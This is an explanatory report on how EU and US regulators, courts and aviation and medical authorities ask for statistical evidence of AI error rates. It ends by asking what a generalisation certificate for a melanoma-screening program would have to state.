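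Under *Annex VII*, a notified body that assesses a biometric system can examine the training and test data where relevant and demand further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own. It can inspect the model's parameters only as a last resort, but it doesn't need them to compute a test-set bound. So the law already lets some assessors do what a generalisation certificate requires, but it doesn't oblige them to draw a random sample or calculate a limit.

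If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate stating that it meets the Act's requirements. The certificate identifies the provider and the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and lists any conditions on its validity. The requirements don't include a maximum error rate, so a buyer can't infer one from the certificate unless the notified body chose to add it. Under *Article 44*, the certificate is valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems. The notified body can suspend or withdraw it earlier if the system no longer complies, so monitoring after the sale is important.

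### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

The requirements in Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the bank's program, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under the Annex I product laws, such as the retina program. The law cites delays in writing the technical standards and setting up national authorities.

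It also clarifies that if a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without further certification until it significantly changes the design. A credit-scoring program that a bank buys in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 15.

The delay in the standards matters because the Act relies on them to define "appropriate" in terms an engineer can check. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a system developed in accordance with it complies with the Act. A provider that follows the standard on accuracy would then have a strong answer to anyone who questioned its tests. The Commission has asked for separate specifications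 on accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*.

The first standard to reach that stage, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in July 2026 (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management standard, so following it doesn't establish how often a company's systems are wrong.

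Work on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. A first draft covered both accuracy and robustness, and its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*. The committee then made accuracy a separate part of the standard. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of the German institute DIN, the start date for work on that part is 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the standard will provide requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in every sector. The abstract doesn't mention confidence limits or sampling, but it is too short to show whether the finished standard will require them. Even if the standard sets no error thresholds, it could specify how to calculate and report an upper limit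 on the error rate.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) might be another place to explain what Article 9 means by a probabilistic threshold. The European committees can draw on international work, such as a draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) on how to select and apply statistical methods when assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO lists the voting on that draft as closed, but it is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards.

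Bias may prove harder. *Standardised bias?* says that agreeing on what bias is and how to mitigate it is complex and politically sensitive, and finds that existing international documents do not address the question directly. A committee setting error limits for separate groups would have to decide which groups need one, how large a gap between them is tolerable, and how to allow for sample size. A group with 100 test cases will usually get a looser limit than one with 2,000, even if the system performs equally well on both.

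### American frameworks and frontier laws

The main federal guidance in the United States is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary. Its statistical advice is better than anything in the text of the AI Act. It recommends pairing accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, reporting uncertainty alongside performance, and documenting how far results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. But it deliberately does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so an organisation can follow all of this advice and still accept a system that is wrong in one case out of five.

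California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws, but these apply to developers of the largest general models and address catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, which include an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

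New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it likewise requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

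In all three states, the developer must show how it plans to prevent disasters and must disclose serious failures. In Illinois, an independent auditor will also review the developer. The laws reasonably set no limit on ordinary errors, because such a limit wouldn't serve their purpose. A catastrophe is too rare to show up in a random sample of a few thousand cases, and there is no fixed source from which to sample a future attacker's plans. But the laws don't protect someone wrongly turned down by a small company's credit-scoring program.

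### Error rates in American courts

Judges had to consider error rates long before legislators took up AI. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court explained how federal judges should decide whether scientific testimony is reliable enough to put before a jury. They should ask whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its "known or potential rate of error" is, whether standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it. On error rates, the Court cited an earlier case that had surveyed studies of voice identification.

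*Daubert* set no maximum error rate. The Court called the inquiry flexible, so a judge may admit a method with a high or unmeasured error rate if other considerations favour it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, requires sufficient facts or data and a reliable method that the expert has reliably applied, but it doesn't mention error rates.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) tried to make the test more exact. Its report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) examined methods such as fingerprint comparison, in which an examiner decides whether two samples come from the same source. An examiner's judgement resembles a neural network in that nobody can work out its error rate by inspecting the steps. PCAST therefore relied on "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers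 know. For false positives, where an examiner declares a match between prints from different people, it reported both the observed rate and an upper 95% confidence limit.

PCAST found only two suitable fingerprint studies, one by the FBI and one by the Miami-Dade County police. The figures below leave out comparisons that examiners called inconclusive.

| Study | False positives | Conclusive comparisons of non-matching prints | Observed rate | Upper limit |
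|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI (2011) | 6 | 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade (2014) | 42 | 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without 35 possible clerical errors | 7 | 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

These upper limits agree with the exact binomial limit used for the retina program, so courts have had a working example of the calculation for a decade. In the table, counting the clerical errors changes the Miami-Dade limit by a factor of four. Whether to count them depends on whether the same slips happen in real cases and whether a second examiner would catch them. Including the inconclusive answers would have a smaller effect, lowering the observed rate in the FBI study from 1 in 604 to about 1 in 680.

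Chance in the selection of comparisons can't plausibly explain the large gap between the two studies. They used different examiners and different prints, and a limit valid for one source of cases may be far too low for another. The calculation also treats the comparisons as independent, although the 3,628 in the FBI study came from 169 examiners, only five of whom made the six false matches. PCAST warned that the rate in casework might be higher, because the examiners knew they were being tested.

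PCAST still accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method, but it wanted jurors to hear that the false-positive rate was substantial and probably higher than many of them would expect. The Department of Justice declined to adopt the report's recommendations, and courts have continued to admit fingerprint evidence. Defence lawyers can use PCAST's upper limits to question an expert, but the limits don't bind judges.

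### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, so a party could avoid it by offering a machine's output directly. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives an example from the federal committee that works on the rules of evidence. In a malpractice case, one side might submit an AI diagnostic report concluding that the doctor missed a diagnosis, without an expert to testify about it. The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces, would admit such output only if it met the same standards as expert testimony. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

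In its draft commentary, the committee suggested that judges consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether someone has validated the process in similar circumstances. The second question is more useful because representative training data don't guarantee an accurate system. A certificate covering patients like the one in the malpractice case would help answer it. But the proposal sets no acceptance threshold and doesn't require a confidence limit, so a judge could also accept weaker evidence.

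Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (LexVisio, 2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference for autumn 2026 to gather more views. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, arguing that the existing rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. That objection has force when an expert presents the analysis, but it is weaker when no expert does, which is the situation the proposal was written for.

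Even a strict version of the rule would not cover some of the most serious decisions, because the federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Wisconsin's rules don't either. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Nobody had yet completed a study of the program's accuracy on Wisconsin's population. The court did not require such a study before judges could use the scores, but it required a written warning that none had been completed.

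## How do aviation and medical regulators ask for evidence of performance on new data?

The Wisconsin court let judges use a risk program before anyone had finished checking it on the state's own population. By contrast, makers of aircraft equipment and higher-risk medical devices usually have to give a regulator evidence and get its approval before they can sell. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in Europe, explicitly asks applicants for generalisation bounds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the best-known AI system for eye disease after a trial on patients. The two approaches are more similar than they seem, because the bounds EASA wanted turned out to be very hard to compute for large networks.

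### Learning assurance

Aviation authorities approve conventional flight software largely by checking how engineers produced it. The engineers write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to one of those requirements, and test the code against them. This doesn't work for a neural network, because none of its millions of parameters can be traced to a particular requirement. EASA's alternative, which it calls learning assurance, is to check the data, the training and the trained model. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency's view that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on operational data not used in training.

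EASA developed the procedure with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. The W adds a second dip for learning. The developer collects and labels data, chooses the type of model and the measures of success, trains the model, and evaluates the result on a test set. The developer then converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and checks it again. Another check, independent of the training, confirms that the developer used the data correctly throughout.

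To fit a network into an aircraft's computer, engineers may delete some of its connections or store its numbers less precisely. Either change can alter the network's outputs, so a certificate based on a limit computed for the laboratory version would not automatically cover the version that flies. Cima and colleagues therefore treat it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after these changes, and EASA asks developers to assess the effect of each one.

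EASA set out its detailed expectations in a concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024), which covers AI systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper is guidance, not law, and EASA warns that it is not yet definitive. But the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects, so it can affect a company's work before any rule exists. EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in service. This suits a generalisation certificate, which has to describe a system that no longer changes.

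### The objectives on generalisation bounds

Under Objective LM-04 of Issue 02, the applicant (the company seeking approval) "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Objective LM-14 asks the applicant to check, once training is over, whether the predicted bounds hold on the test data. For each objective, EASA gives "anticipated" means of compliance, which are methods it expects to accept but may still revise.

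The bound in LM-04 limits the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation. The concept paper writes it as

$$\Pr\big(G(f, D_{\text{train}}) < \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where $G$ is the gap for the model $f$ trained on the data $D_{\text{train}}$, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap that the applicant predicts, and $\delta$ is the permitted rate of false statements. Adding the gap to the training error gives a generalisation certificate. Suppose that a landing aid misplaces the runway in 1% of its training pictures, and that the gap is below 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Its true error rate is then below 3%, at the same confidence.

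A small gap doesn't make a system accurate. A landing aid that fails on 30% of its training pictures and 30% of new ones has no gap. Neither objective sets a maximum gap or error rate. The applicant defines acceptable levels for its performance measures, as the provider does under Article 9 of the AI Act. Under another objective, LM-09, the applicant must include the test results in the safety assessment and explain any divergence from the measures used for LM-04. An aviation applicant has less freedom than a seller of recruitment software because the safety assessment considers how a wrong output would affect the aircraft.

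EASA's main suggestion for meeting LM-04 is statistical learning theory, which can bound the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data, using the amount of training data and the model's complexity. The concept paper gives a classical formula that measures complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of models can label in every possible way. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, which is small by modern standards, and ten million training cases, the formula allows a gap of about 55 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take roughly 124 billion cases. Newer methods give tighter bounds, but EASA concluded from its first study with Daedalean, published in 2020, that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

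EASA therefore lets applicants compute a bound in the testing phase instead. This bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large test set in addition to the training data. It is in effect the test-set bound used for the retina program, so applicants can meet an objective drawn from learning theory by counting errors on new cases.

The fallback makes LM-14 harder to interpret. If the applicant computed its bound from the test set, checking the bound against the same set proves nothing, and the applicant would need a second test set. If the bound came from the training data, the check is meaningful but can be too easy to pass. A bound that allows a gap of 55 points would hold for almost any test result, while a tighter bound could fail, so a simple comparison favours loose bounds.

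A successful check also makes the prediction less important. Suppose the landing aid with a predicted error rate below 3% makes 40 errors on 2,000 new pictures. The exact upper limit from the test alone is about 2.6%, which is already lower than the predicted 3%. The prediction is more useful when the test contradicts it. If the landing aid made 100 errors, the engineers would have strong evidence that the prediction's assumptions did not hold, perhaps because the training pictures came from a different source.

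### Test data and the operational domain

The value of a test-phase bound depends on its test set. For safety-related uses, EASA asks applicants to allocate the test data independently, which it explains as sharing no data point with the training and validation data. That requirement alone would be too weak. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 1,800 in the last minute of a landing, all of the same runway in the same weather. A developer could train on the odd-numbered pictures and test on the even-numbered ones without sharing a data point, but the result would show little about performance at other airports. EASA asks for stricter independence in more critical uses. For a landing aid, a sensible rule would reserve whole flights, or even whole airports, for testing.

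The guidance also notes that repeated testing can spoil a test set. If engineers change the data or the training after poor results, they may need a new independent test set. Cima and colleagues add that comparing several models on the test data may invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control the comparison.

EASA prefers real test data, supplemented where appropriate by synthetic cases, such as flight at or beyond the aircraft's normal limits. These cases can reveal dangerous failures that a random sample would probably miss. But if the developer mixes them into the sample and reports one average, that average no longer measures performance on ordinary flights. The simplest solution is to report the two results separately.

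According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA also wants evidence that the operational domain, which it calls the operational design domain, contains no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, each covering a narrow range of every condition, so that the developer can see which boxes contain too little data. This helps because a single error rate could be low even if the landing aid always failed in a rare combination of fog and low sun.

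However, the number of boxes grows quickly as conditions are added. Eight conditions with five ranges each give 390,625 boxes. Certifying an error rate below 1% in each box, at 95% confidence, would take at least 299 error-free cases per box, or about 117 million cases. A developer can realistically check that every important box contains some data, but can't compute a useful limit on the error rate in each one. The paper describes proving complete coverage in complex domains as a significant engineering hurdle.

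### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU, according to EASA's closing presentation (2024). Its members were the French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus's safety consultancy Airbus Protect, and Numalis, which makes software for checking neural networks. The presentation lists LM-04 and LM-14 among the project's main targets.

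The researchers tested selected bounds first on small public datasets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control messages, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The MLEAP consortium reports that the bounds could limit the generalisation gap precisely for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep neural networks. Different bounds also behaved differently depending on the design of the network, so the researchers could not generalise from one method to the others. Some measures based on the size of a network's parameters were even negatively correlated with generalisation, so they tended to give better scores to networks that did worse on new data.

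An applicant with a small network may be able to comply with LM-04 as EASA originally intended, but one with a deep network, the usual choice for images and speech, would probably need the test-phase bound. The finding is specific to the bounds the consortium selected and does not rule out better ones.

The consortium recommended supplementing bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of cases. For example, if a message might refer to either of two aircraft, the system could list both call signs so that the controller can ask again. The usual guarantee assumes that new messages resemble the ones the developer used to calibrate the system, so the developer still needs representative data.

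The project also found no reliable way to measure how representative data are. Drawing on more than 80 references, the researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. No tool they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all the methods needed careful interpretation by experts. This affects both training bounds and test-set bounds, because they assume that the sample comes from the source named in the certificate.

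The speech task shows how hard it can be to count cases. Its target was a word error rate of 10%, where errors are wrong, missing or extra words. The Airbus data included 150 hours of recordings with French and Chinese accents, while the public datasets listed in the presentation ranged from about one hour to 20 hours. Many hours of speech contain many words but far fewer speakers, and a system that misunderstands one controller's accent will repeat the same mistakes. A binomial calculation that treated every word as independent would therefore give an upper limit on the error rate that is too low. Sampling whole speakers would be safer, but it would leave far fewer cases.

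The project aimed for 95% accuracy in damage detection. If this means missing at most 5% of damage, the developer needs to test the system on at least 59 new examples of damage, with no misses, to certify it at 95% confidence. The consortium asks what 95% accuracy means in practice and how the other 5% is distributed. The distribution matters because a system that misses a few small dents of every kind is less worrying than one that misses every lightning strike near an engine.

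### When engineers can check every input

MLEAP's collision-avoidance task is one of the unusual problems for which a developer can sometimes do without statistics altogether. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of a possible collision and advise how to avoid it. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations, defined by variables such as the distance and angle of the other aircraft, and stored the answers in a table. Even after a roughly 180-fold reduction, the table for horizontal manoeuvres is more than 2 gigabytes, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

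The table gives the intended answer for every listed situation, so the network can be tested on all of them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They store every situation that the network gets wrong in a small lookup table, which the finished system checks first. Their best designs, with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes each, reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the lookup table corrected the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

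Within its limits, this guarantee is much stronger than a generalisation certificate. It has no confidence level because it doesn't rely on a sample. But it covers only the situations on the grid, and real aircraft also fly between the grid points. It shows only that the network agrees with the table, whose advice may not always be good. The tables for the full ACAS X specifications are also up to 10,000 times larger than those in the experiment. The method can't be used for a landing camera, because nobody can list every possible picture of a runway with the right answer for each.

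Christensen and colleagues say that EASA's guidelines require completely correct outputs. That is stricter than LM-04, which asks for a probabilistic statement. But they are right that a finite test cannot prove a system correct over a large range of inputs. Where a wrong output could cause a collision, an exhaustive check is worth doing if the problem is small enough.

### From guidance to rules

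The European objectives are guidance, but they may soon lead to formal rules. EASA intended Issue 02 as a basis for such rules, and in November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which EASA presents as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on pilots, air traffic controllers, drone airspace and aerodromes, so the eventual rules could cover far more than the cockpit.

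EASA's proposed general specifications are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

The agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent, and covers more techniques (EASA, 2026). One is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A bound like the one in LM-04 fits this technique poorly because the system's actions affect which situations it meets next, so the cases are not an i.i.d. sample.

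Both documents are still proposals, so the demand for quantifiable bounds in Issue 02 is not yet binding and its wording could change. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking more broadly how the applicant verified that the model performs its function adequately and has "generalisation and robustness properties". A company could answer with a test-set bound, an exhaustive check or several kinds of evidence together. This flexibility is sensible given the MLEAP results, but an authority that asks only the broad question may receive an average score with no confidence limit.

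The US Federal Aviation Administration has concentrated on learning from individual applications, while EASA began with general objectives. The American approach avoids asking for a bound that nobody can compute, but it gives the next applicant less notice of what evidence will be enough.

### The IDx-DR trial

Medicine has a longer tradition of testing finished products on people. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks images of the retina for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). It was the first AI system authorised to make this kind of diagnostic decision without a doctor interpreting the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported the decisive study in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). Abràmoff founded the company that made the program, so the safeguards in the study's design matter.

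The developers froze the program before the trial. The researchers recruited 900 people with diabetes but no history of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff photographed the patients' eyes after brief training, as they would in ordinary use, and the program decided whether each patient had more than mild retinopathy. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin separately established the correct answers from more detailed photographs and scans.

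The trial had separate goals for missed disease and needless referrals, which a single limit on the overall error rate would not have distinguished. The program had to correctly identify more than 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of people without it (specificity).

Complete results were available for 819 patients. The program identified 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The published report adjusts the rates slightly for the way the trial recruited its patients:

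| Measure | Goal | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above the goal. The report also counts the sensitivity goal as met because the observed rate is above it, but the interval includes 82%. The trial therefore did not establish, at 95% confidence, that the program finds more than 85% of cases.

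On a one-sided generalisation certificate, 25 misses among 198 patients with the disease give an upper limit of about 17.2% on the true miss rate. The program would have failed a rule that this limit must not exceed 15%. To pass with the same proportion of misses, the trial would have needed roughly 640 patients with the disease, and so more than 2,600 patients in total. Applying the rule to the limit rather than the observed rate can matter, because a program with a true sensitivity of 83% would still score above 85% in about 22% of samples of 198 patients with the disease.

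The authorisation can still be reasonable. Many people with diabetes, like those in the town without an eye specialist, would otherwise not be examined, and a missed case may be caught at a later screening. A regulator may reasonably accept more statistical uncertainty in those circumstances, but it should state whether its goal applies to the observed rate or to the confidence limit.

In the trial, the program could give an answer for 96.1% of patients with a usable reference diagnosis. The sensitivity and specificity leave out the other patients, much as the fingerprint figures in the PCAST report leave out inconclusive comparisons. If a clinic refers everyone whose pictures the program can't read, those patients remain safe but add to the specialists' work. The confidence interval also doesn't cover all the differences between clinics, and ten sites are a small sample of American primary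 care.

### What the FDA requires of later devices

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category of device, retinal diagnostic software, and set conditions for later products in it. Those conditions come closer to a generalisation certificate than anything in the AI Act. The maker must test clinical performance under the expected conditions of use and give a confidence interval for each measure. It needs a good reason to treat several images from one patient as independent. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity, so the FDA judges whether the results are good enough for the proposed use.

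These conditions apply to only one category of device. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but a new trial on patients is often unnecessary. For example, a company whose program marks suspicious areas on scans might test it on stored images with known diagnoses. Even if those images are a fresh random sample, they can't show whether clinic staff will take usable pictures, as the IDx-DR trial could.

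In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance with confidence intervals and examine results for relevant groups of patients. The guidance does not bind companies, though a maker that ignores it can expect questions. International regulators are moving in a similar direction. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from IMDRF, the forum where medical device regulators coordinate their work, covers the whole life of an AI device. It builds on earlier principles that emphasise data quality and model transparency.

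Public records suggest that trials like the one for IDx-DR are uncommon. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices and found that 126 had undergone only retrospective studies, which use data that already exist. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked at 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%, and randomised trials for only 22. The FDA may have received confidential evidence that its public summaries omit, but hospitals can't use that evidence to choose between products.

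### Theoretical bounds and prospective tests

EASA asked for a limit with an explicit confidence level, but the available theory could not provide a useful one for large networks. The IDx-DR trial used new cases from real clinics, but its success on sensitivity depended on the observed rate rather than on a confidence limit. A regulator could combine the two approaches by drawing new cases prospectively, as the trial did, computing an upper confidence limit on the error rate, and requiring that limit to be below a threshold fixed in advance. This needs no new mathematics, because EASA's test-phase fallback and the trial's confidence intervals already use the same kind of calculation.

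The approach suits medicine better than aviation. Retinopathy is common enough among people with diabetes for a trial of 900 to include about 200 cases, and a regulator may tolerate a miss rate above 10% when the alternative is no examination. Near-collisions between aircraft are rare, and researchers cannot recruit them for a trial. Aviation also aims to make catastrophic failures as rare as one in a billion flight hours. A test-set bound can show how often a landing camera misreads a runway, but the safety case for the whole aircraft also has to rely on backup systems, pilots and monitors that detect when the camera is outside its operational domain.

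## What would a certificate have to state?

A regulator that required fresh test cases and a confidence limit would still have to decide what else the certificate must state. Suppose a dermatologist finds a suspicious mole and plans to cut it out. A program examines a magnified photograph of the mole and advises either removing it now or checking it again in three months. The mole might be melanoma, which kills more people than any other skin cancer and is much easier to treat early.

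### The system and its operational domain

The certificate has to identify one version of the program. The EU already requires this in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex. Every unit of the driving system needs an identification covering its hardware and software, which must change when a new version alters what the unit does. The manufacturer must also notify the authority if it changes a sensor or how it is installed, and the authority can then reassess the vehicle.

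The mole program needs similar treatment, because its advice depends on the camera, the software that crops and compresses the photographs, and the cut-off score above which the program advises removal, as well as on the neural network. Raising the cut-off makes the program miss more melanomas, even though the network is unchanged.

The tested program must also be the one that patients get. Some PAC-Bayes bounds make this harder because they cover a randomised version of the network. This version draws new parameters for each photograph, at random from a range around the trained values, and the bound limits its average error. A hospital would normally install the single trained network, which such a bound doesn't cover. The maker could sell the randomised version, but it might give different advice about the same photograph on different days. The certificate should state which version it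 covers.

The vehicle rules also require a description of the operational domain, including the maximum speed, the type of road, the country and conditions such as the absence of snow. For the mole program, the description would cover the patients, the hospitals, the camera and the parts of the body. It should also cover how moles are selected, because moles that a dermatologist already finds suspicious are far more likely to be melanomas than the ones people photograph at home.

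### How the testers chose the cases

The mix of test cases can change the result, as with the Spanish program that detects false complaints. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a program that scores 94% on one tester's mix of cat and dog pictures and 86% on another's. A certificate therefore has to state how the testers chose the cases, as well as how many they used.

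Hospitals can draw patients at random from a list, but there is no list of the obstacles that trains will meet. Wiesbrock proposes writing down how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, since snow, for example, is more common in winter. An algorithm fills in what is missing to produce a full probability model, and the testers draw their cases from it. A limit computed this way depends on the assumed frequencies, so the certificate would have to state them and explain where they came from.

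### Who decided the correct answers

A test counts an error whenever the program's answer differs from the label, but the label may be wrong. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists to classify tissue from 792 suspicious lesions at eight German hospitals as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, harmless mole or another diagnosis. All eight agreed in only 53.5% of cases, and on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas. The panel's diagnosis differed from that of the hospital's own pathologist in 118 cases, or 14.9%.

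Some of these differences wouldn't affect the decision to operate, such as those between invasive and non-invasive melanoma. But in at least 56 cases, or 7% of the total, either the panel or the hospital diagnosed melanoma and the other did not. A program that always agreed with the panel would be marked wrong about 7% of the time in a test that used the hospitals' labels, so it would fail a 5% error threshold.

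Labels that dermatologists assign from photographs are probably even less reliable. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* measured dermatologists' agreement on skin images, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. They scored 0.456 on ordinary images and 0.275 on difficult ones that neural networks also got wrong. The pathologists in the German study scored 0.701, although they chose from a different set of diagnoses. If dermatologists label the same photographs that the program sees, a mistake they share with the program will count as a correct answer.

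The certificate should therefore state how many people labelled each case, what evidence they used, how often they disagreed and how they settled disagreements. It should also say which patients the labelled cases represent. About 86% of the German patients had skin of type II or III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Only one of the 792 lesions came from a patient with type VI skin, and none from a patient recorded as type V. A test on this sample couldn't support a certificate for patients with dark skin.

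### Which mistakes count

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about the same by never reporting a melanoma. Accuracy also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, although the first can be fatal and the second usually leads to a small operation and some anxiety.

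A loss that tracks harm has to weight missed melanomas and false alarms differently. The designer could count each missed melanoma as, say, 20 false alarms and limit the weighted total. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such factor assumes that a death can be weighed against the efficient use of a health service, which is ethically controversial. They also warn that combined measures can make the weighting hard for an auditor to see. The F-score, for instance, combines the share of melanomas found with the share of alarms that were correct, using a formula that makes it hard to tell how much each one counts.

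Separate limits for missed melanomas and needless removals, like the two goals in the IDx-DR trial, are easier to understand, and the exact binomial calculation works for each. If each limit has 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Whoever sets the two thresholds still has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other, but can now do so openly.

### Why no theorem supplies the threshold

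If a program misses 15 of 500 melanomas in a test, statistics can put an upper limit of 4.9% on its miss rate. Whether 4.9% is acceptable depends on what patients gain in return. Suppose an authority lets the program miss up to 5% of melanomas and advise removing up to 45% of harmless lesions. Among 1,000 lesions like those in the German study, about 340 would be melanomas. A program exactly at both thresholds would delay 17 of those diagnoses by three months and spare about 360 people an operation, or about 21 operations avoided for each delayed diagnosis. A larger test would make these estimates more precise, but a patient who fears cancer and one who fears surgery could still disagree about whether the exchange is worthwhile.

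The law doesn't settle the matter either. The draft AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a criterion that *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* calls unworkable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to describe procedures and leave the main value judgements to providers.

### Ways to set the threshold

The German study allows a rough comparison with human performance. The dermatologists' first diagnosis was something other than melanoma for 35 (13%) of the 272 lesions that the panel called melanomas. They suspected melanoma in 168 (32%) of the 520 other lesions. A program that only had to match these diagnoses could miss 13% of melanomas. But the dermatologists' true miss rate is probably higher, because the study includes only lesions that a dermatologist chose to have examined and so leaves out any melanomas they dismissed.

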